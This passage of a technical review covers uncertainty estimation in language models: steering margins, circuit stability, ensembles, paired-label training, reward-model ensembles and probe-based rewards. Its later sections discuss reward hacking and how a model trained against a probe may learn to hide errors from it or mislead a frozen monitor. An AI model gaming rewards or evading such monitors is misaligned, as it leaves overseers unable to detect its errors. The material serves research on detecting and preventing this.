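Steering can also produce the uncertainty score. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measure how hard they have to push a model's hidden states before its answer changes. They apply the Jacobian lens to the last ten layers at the end of the prompt and find the token that ranks first in the most layers. They then push the hidden states in those ten layers towards or away from that token, in steps of 1% of each state's length, up to 50%. The margin is the smallest push that changes the meaning of the answer, and a small margin counts as high uncertainty.

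Across five question sets and three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in all 15 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The AUROCs ranged from 0.558 to 0.751. Average token entropy, which needs no interventions, did better in 11 of the 15 cases.

A calculation suggests why the margin overlaps with output confidence. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. The difference in log probability is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. If each 0.01 step of steering reduces the difference by 0.2, the answer changes at a margin of 0.11. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.41 and the answer changes at 0.03. If steering were equally effective on every question, the margin would be output confidence on a different scale. The margin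 can add information only where the same amount of steering affects some questions more than others.

Komanduri and colleagues tested this by combining the margin with other scores in a logistic regression. Adding the margin to the agreement among ten sampled answers raised the AUROC in all 15 cases, for example from 0.653 to 0.752 for Gemma-3-12B on trivia. Adding it to token entropy raised the AUROC in 11 cases but lowered it for all three models on medical exam questions, by 0.007 to 0.032. The margin seems to add information, but not reliably, and computing it requires generating up to 100 steered answers per question.

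In their most interesting experiment, they trained each model on Wikipedia facts about some of the people, places and works in PopQA and left out others as controls. If the margin reflects missing knowledge, it should rise only for the ones the model learned about.

| Model | Accuracy, taught | Change in margin, taught | Accuracy, controls | Change in margin, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 55% | +0.018 | 11% → 10% | −0.006 |
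| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 33% | +0.018 | 5% → 6% | +0.016 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6% → 43% | +0.007 | 6% → 7% | −0.002 |

Llama and Gemma behaved as predicted. Qwen's margins rose almost as much for subjects it was not trained on, so most of its increase came from training in general. Komanduri and colleagues also emphasise that margins grew on questions where a wrong answer became right. For Llama, the margin on those questions rose from 0.040 to 0.072, while it fell slightly on questions that stayed wrong. But right answers already had larger margins before training, so selecting answers that became right would produce a rise anyway. For Qwen, margins rose by 0.029 on the few control answers that became right by chance, nearly as much as the 0.034 rise on taught answers that became right.

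Although the margin is computed using interventions, it isn't a causal explanation of uncertainty. A small margin shows that the answer is fragile, but not whether the model is missing a fact or the question has several right answers. For example, a model equally willing to say "heat" or "fuel" would change its answer after a slight push. A comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions would show whether the chosen token matters. Kumaran and colleagues, whose work Komanduri and colleagues mention, came closer to a causal explanation when they found that internal representations of confidence can influence whether a model declines to answer.

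### How stable the explanations are

An explanation is of little use if slightly different questions would have produced another one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested for this problem in circuits, sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. They used three standard tasks, such as choosing the right verb form, and three small language models. For each, they drew 100 random resamples of the data, used each one to search for the circuit again, and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit.

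The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 0.799. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In one task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits from seven reasonable settings ranged from 10 to 33 connections, and one had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit. Six of the seven reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so comparing their accuracy could not show which one was right.

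Some of this variation comes from using fast approximations of the effect of removing a connection. But even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and recommend that researchers report how their results change under resampling.

None of their tasks concerns uncertainty, and the problem affects some uncertainty studies more than others. Teplica and colleagues removed whole layers and used exact interventions, so they avoided both the approximations and the choice among thousands of connections. Harshavardhan chose 20 rival pairs from tens of thousands using 400 questions, and a different sample might well have produced other pairs. U-Space depends on the word lists and the layer rather than on a sample of questions. Rebuilding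 it from a random half of the words would show whether a token keeps its label.

### Mechanisms spread over several networks

A component explanation of disagreement has to cover several networks whose units don't correspond. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. There is no reason for the order of units to match when members are trained from different starting weights, so unit 17 in one member may play the same role as unit 300 in another or have no counterpart at all. Researchers therefore can't simply average the hidden states or remove the same direction from every member. Because disagreement exists only between members, a full explanation also has to describe how each member reached its prediction and identify where they diverged, and each description may be unstable.

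Hidden states are easier to compare across ensemble members when the members share weights. Adapters on one base model start from the same hidden states, and the probes in an ensemble all read the same ones. For separately trained language models, the Jacobian lens could describe hidden states in common terms, using the words each state makes more likely. One could then check whether the member with the unusual answer also shows more signs of incompleteness.

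Researchers can also intervene in one member at a time without matching units between members. Suppose one member predicts 0.9 / 0.1 and the other predicts 0.1 / 0.9. Researchers then replace the second member's hidden state at one layer with the state it has there when given a slightly reworded question. If the second member now predicts 0.9 / 0.1, disagreement falls from 0.368 to zero, and the change in wording and that layer are good places to look for the cause.

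Ensemble scores can therefore be explained in terms of the input at least as well as representation-based scores can. The covariance formula accounts for the whole variance and needs no labels, whereas attributing a probe's score to the input explains uncertainty only if the probe measures uncertainty rather than something correlated with it. Mechanisms are easier to propose and test in a single network, but interventions so far have mostly changed answers or wording, not uncertainty measured separately from both. An ensemble can already give a useful explanation to a doctor deciding which blood test to repeat, but a developer who wants to know why a model fails to recall a drug's side effects has a better chance of finding out by inspecting the hidden states of a single network.

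## Improving the estimate, and using it to improve the model

Improving an uncertainty estimate and improving the model are separate tasks, although the same labelled errors can help with both. A better estimate makes it easier to decide which of the model's answers to check, without changing those answers. Training the model with the estimate changes its answers and can make the estimate less reliable.

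### Finding out what is wrong with an estimate

The first step is to collect a few hundred labelled answers of the kind the model gives in use. If the score ranks errors well but its probabilities are wrong, rescaling the score is enough for either an ensemble or a probe. If the ranking is poor, the remedy depends on the method.

An ensemble may have too few members to measure disagreement reliably. If the members' predictions follow a bell curve, the typical error of a variance computed from $M$ members is a fraction $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ of the true variance, which is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty. Someone with ten members can check for this noise by splitting them into two groups of five and correlating the groups' disagreement scores over many inputs. More members would help if the correlation is low, but if it is high, the score is already stable and more members of the same kind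 will add little.

Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of 3-billion-parameter reward models on a summarisation dataset. Disagreement among three models didn't rise steadily as the predicted reward moved away from the true one, and using five didn't fix the problem. The researchers suspect that models of this size are too small to capture people's preferences well.

Testing a probe on both held-out answers from its training dataset and other datasets helps show how to improve it. If the probe does badly on both, another layer, token or target may work better. More labels are worth collecting if the AUROC is still rising as the training set grows. If the probe fails only on new datasets, its training data is probably too narrow. Adding other kinds of questions may help, as may using semantic entropy labels, which transferred better than correctness labels in tests by Kossen and colleagues.

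Suppose an ensemble of five language models answers 1,000 questions about drugs and gets 100 wrong. The members disagree on 60 of these errors. On the other 40, they all repeat false claims that were common in their training text. Five more members trained on the same text will probably repeat them too. As an ensemble grows, its disagreement score approaches a value that depends on how much such models vary. If all such models answer confidently, but 98% repeat a false claim and 2% give the right answer, mutual information approaches 0.098, far below the 0.693 it would approach if they split evenly.

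A probe can learn from the 40 errors once someone has labelled them. The new training set should also include correct answers about similar drugs on which the members agreed, or the probe may just learn to flag the subject. About ten of the errors, involving false claims that don't appear in the other 30, should be kept for testing. If the probe can't detect those, it has probably memorised the ones it was trained on. The hidden states may not distinguish these false claims from true ones at any layer, in which case the information has to come from outside the model, for example from a search for supporting documents.

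The same labels are less useful with an ensemble. A classifier trained on the members' outputs can learn which disagreements predict errors, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all five members confidently give the same answer.

### Training on two answers to each question

Ensemble members can also share errors because none of them can learn some distinction. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trained single models to estimate the part of their uncertainty that comes from such failures. The training data contains two independent answers to each question, such as labels from two people. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second given the first. If its predicted probabilities are already correct, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. A larger improvement means the model had more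 left to learn.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the idea with a model that looks at X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Perhaps every scan with this prediction is ambiguous. Or perhaps half of them clearly show that a cast is necessary and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. One label per scan gives the same result in both cases, because half the labels are "cast". Labels from two doctors reveal the difference:

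| Scans with a 50% prediction | Both say "cast" | Both say "no cast" | Doctors differ | Chance of a second "cast" after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Half clear each way | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.0 |

Johnson and colleagues turn this into an estimate of epistemic variance:

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big]$$

$p(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, and $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability it gives $y$ as the second answer when the first answer was also $y$. For "cast", $V$ is $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$ if all the scans are ambiguous and $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$ if they are clear.

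To see why this works, let $q$ be the true probability of "cast" for a scan, which may vary among scans that the model treats alike. A calibrated model predicts the average of $q$. Two independent doctors both say "cast" with probability $q^2$, so $V$ is the average of $q^2$ minus the square of the average of $q$. This is the variance of $q$, or the average squared difference between the prediction and $q$. For the clear scans, the prediction is 0.5 and $q$ is 0 or 1, so the squared difference is always 0.25.

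The method requires a second answer from an outside source only during training. When the model is used, it generates an answer and computes that answer's probability twice, once without a hint and once with the answer itself as the hint.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each label. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. For each method, the table compares the predicted squared error with the actual squared error, summed over classes. SNGP, the single network that estimates uncertainty from its last-layer features, appears twice, once with its usual estimate and once with training on pairs.

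| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance was the same in both versions, although its error nearly tripled. SNGP trained on pairs predicted its own average error almost exactly and was as accurate as the ensemble on the ordinary images. But the test images were similar to the training images, and the method relies on calibration, which may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

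Pairs of labels can also help correct an existing ensemble. Suppose the answer is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, and the ensemble predicts $p$. The average of $(y_1-p)(y_2-p)$ over many labelled pairs estimates the squared error of $p$, because the noise in two independent labels cancels. Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the estimated variance and use the results to find a factor for scaling up that variance. In the table above, the ensemble's variance would need to be about 4 times as large on the ordinary images and 11 times as large on the harder ones, so a factor from one kind of data may be badly wrong for another. Scaling also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't be used to identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

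Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two labels per input to any number $k$. Their model predicts a mixture of possible label distributions, such as "half of these scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't". They call the model higher-order calibrated if the mixture is right for each group of inputs that receive the same prediction. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is then right on average within each group, though it can still be wrong for a particular input. The method can correct a model that has already been trained, and the definition can be used to test ensembles.

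More labels per input describe the mixture in more detail, and with $k$ labels per input the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. However, the number of labelled examples the correction needs grows with the number of possible label combinations. With ten classes, there are 100 combinations of two labels and 100,000 of five. Two labels per input are enough for a measure of uncertainty based on the Brier score.

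*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pair prediction to numerical answers, where the correlation between the two predicted answers indicates epistemic uncertainty. It also confirms that a model trained on one answer per input can estimate only total uncertainty, unless one makes assumptions about how the data were generated.

All these methods need independent answers, which limits where they can be used. Several doctors can read the same scan, but a patient's illness has only one outcome. Two websites that copied a claim from the same source don't provide independent answers either, which is a problem for language models trained on web text.

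Johnson and colleagues avoided this difficulty by generating true statements about the digits of π and training a 19-million-parameter language model on pairs of them. They measured confidence as $p(y)/p(y\mid y)$, which is 1 when seeing the statement $y$ as a hint doesn't change its probability. Filtering statements by how far this value was from 1 removed false ones as well as or better than using the statement's probability or grouping sampled answers by meaning. But some malformed statements had a confidence of about 10,000 or more, and a calibrated model's confidence can't exceed 1, so the model was not fully calibrated even in this simple setting.

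### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers often train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. At first the answers improve, but with enough training the reward can keep rising while the quality falls, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Lowering the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain may prevent it.

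Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Here is how the three rules treat some invented scores, with half the variance as the penalty:

| Answer | True quality | Five rewards | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
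|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fools one reward model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.52 |
| Fools all five | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Using the lowest score and penalizing variance both stop one mistaken reward model from making a poor answer look better than a good one. But all three rules still prefer a poor answer when every model in the ensemble mistakenly gives it a high score.

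The reward models in the experiment had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. They either chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt or trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

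All three rules improved quality when used to select the best of many answers, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Plain averaging also produced large gains, so much of the benefit didn't depend on penalising disagreement. But with noisy labels, averaging was the only rule that eventually led to overoptimisation.

Using the lowest score or the variance penalty in reinforcement learning reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Giving this penalty a weight of 0.01 eliminated overoptimisation without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers considerably worse.

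These results depend on a simulated judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and found more persistent problems. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using a different random seed and sample of text for each, then fine-tuned each model into five reward models with different seeds. On familiar data, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

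Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, to choose summaries, which they compared with those of the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model limits the variety of a reward ensemble. Averaging the members' rewards usually performed as well or nearly as well as the more cautious rules, which is further evidence that the benefit of an ensemble doesn't come mainly from its disagreement score.

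Even separately pretrained reward models shared some mistakes. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the human preference data, but about half of the assistant's answers after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for overall quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members scored these changes favourably, so the problem could not be detected from their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

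Zhang and colleagues used the last-layer formula instead of an ensemble. In a simulation like that of Coste and colleagues, the formula's uncertainty rose as the predicted reward moved away from the true one. They used it to penalise each answer separately, and also in a new method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which applies one penalty to the whole set of answers. AdvPO finds the final-layer weights, within the range of uncertainty, that give the language model's answers the least advantage over a set of reference answers. The penalty works out to

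$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

where $g$ is the average embedding of the language model's answers minus that of the reference answers. Suppose two answers differ from their references by (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the earlier example of the formula, each difference has an uncertainty of 0.5. But $g$ is zero, so there is no penalty, because any mistake in the second weight raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other. This makes AdvPO less cautious than penalising each answer, but it can also miss answers whose individual rewards are badly wrong.

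Zhang and colleagues then trained language models on human preferences and had both GPT-4 and human judges compare the models' answers. The dialogue data came from Anthropic and the summarisation data from Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of wins and losses for the first method in each comparison; nearly all the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty per answer v. ordinary training | 33.5 / 27 | 50 / 30 |
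| Last-layer penalty per answer v. three-model ensemble | 39.5 / 31 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO v. ordinary training | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO v. ordinary training with reference answers | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO v. three-model ensemble | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

Last-layer uncertainty improved the results even when used as a simple penalty on each answer. The comparisons with the ensemble are harder to interpret because they used a single 7-billion-parameter reward model against three 3-billion-parameter ones, and a larger reward model may give better rewards regardless of its uncertainty estimate. For summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage over ordinary training came from the reference answers. Its lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16 when ordinary training also used them.

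AdvPO also beat an ensemble of five low-rank adapters, by 65.5% to 19% on dialogue and 84% to 16% on summaries. Ensembles of several linear heads on a shared network may be weaker still, since *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which they limited reward hacking less well than adapter ensembles did. None of these comparisons tests the last-layer formula against an ensemble of separately pretrained models of the same size.

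### A probe as the reward

A probe can provide the reward directly. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model for long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger language model with access to web search, marks the claims as supported or false.
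2. Train one probe to find claims in the model's hidden states and another to predict which are false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, ask the model whether to keep, retract or correct it, and let it write the correction or retraction.
4. Score the result with two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, trained on Gemini's grades. Multiply the score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma model provides.
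5. Update the model by reinforcement learning to make highly scored responses more likely.

The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. Computing rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,000.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes the effects of using probes to flag claims as the model writes and selecting the best of 32 corrections for each flagged claim. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 13 from correcting or retracting claims, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, where they influenced the rest of the answer. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations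 when it used the same probes and left its own corrections in the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, attributes 24.9 points of that reduction to the corrections' influence on later text. About half of the complete system's improvement therefore comes from monitoring and correction that require no reinforcement learning.

The monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model then corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and failed to properly repair the other 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, the probes therefore missed 44, and the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and failed to properly repair about 24.

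The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it didn't improve just by saying less. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and its score on MMLU fell by two. However, Gemini graded both the training data and the final answers. If it consistently accepts some false claims, the probes may have learned to accept them too, and the evaluation would not reveal this. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, which reduces the risk. A stronger test would use human graders who didn't help build the system.

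### Why training can make the signal less informative

A model trained to score well on a probe can improve its score by no longer making a mistake, or by making it in a form the probe doesn't detect. Either change makes the remaining errors harder to find.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a probe flags 75 of them. If training removes exactly those 75, the model will still make the 25 errors the probe missed. If training instead hides the 75 from the probe, the model will still make all 100. The probe will flag no errors in either case, so its score will look equally good, and only labels from another source can show which case has occurred.

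Ensembles have the same problem. When Coste and colleagues trained on the average reward with noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models rose about 2.5-fold. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. This smaller increase is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because the training selected for agreement. The separate judge's higher scores show that the answers were better.

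If the probe reads the hidden states of the model in training, the model can learn to change those states without changing its text. This is easiest when the training procedure adjusts each weight according to its effect on the probe's output. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this, because the copy always computes the same hidden states for the same text. The trained model can then improve its score only by writing something different. Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two members of Goodfire, describes the hope that this design will make learning not to hallucinate easier than learning to evade detection.

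A model can still learn to write text that misleads a frozen probe. Reward models are usually frozen during language model training too, and the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested still rewarded unnecessary lists. Goodfire's legibility and relevance ratings rule out some misleading text, but a clear, relevant false claim could pass both. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might eventually teach the model to evade the probes.

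They did test whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. Using the probes this way to choose among 32 corrections gave nearly the same success rates as running them on the frozen copy. This is good evidence that they still ranked corrections about as well, but it comes from one training run and doesn't show whether the probes' probabilities were still calibrated.

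*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows why calibration needs its own check. The experiments trained models with rewards for verifiable answers, not rewards from a probe. A probe fitted before this training predicted whether a problem's answer could be derived. Its weights stayed fixed, but its inputs were hidden states from the changing model. In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. However, the probe classified any positive score as "derivable", and by the end of training the average score was positive even for problems without a derivable answer. It ranged from 2 to 13 for those problems and from 22 to 27 for the others. The original cutoff of zero therefore no longer separated the averages, but a cutoff of about 17 would have done so in every run.

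A check for lost information can combine these tests:

1. Before training, choose a source of labels that plays no part in the reward, such as human experts.
2. At several points during training, collect new answers and label them without looking at the uncertainty score.
3. Record the error rate, along with the AUROC and calibration of the original score.
4. For a probe, train a new one on some of the labelled answers, using the trained model's hidden states, and test it on the rest.

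If the reward rises but the error rate doesn't fall, the model is probably exploiting the reward. If the new probe works and the original doesn't, the hidden states still contain the information in a different form. If neither works, the hidden states may not reveal the remaining errors, or the new probe may have had too few errors to learn from.

For an ensemble, an extra reward model with different pretraining can replace the new probe. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining gave the selected answers much lower scores than the reward model that had chosen them. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave higher scores than the differently pretrained ones, which hid part of the problem. But an extra reward model trained on the same preferences may also favour unnecessary lists, so people still need to read some of the answers.
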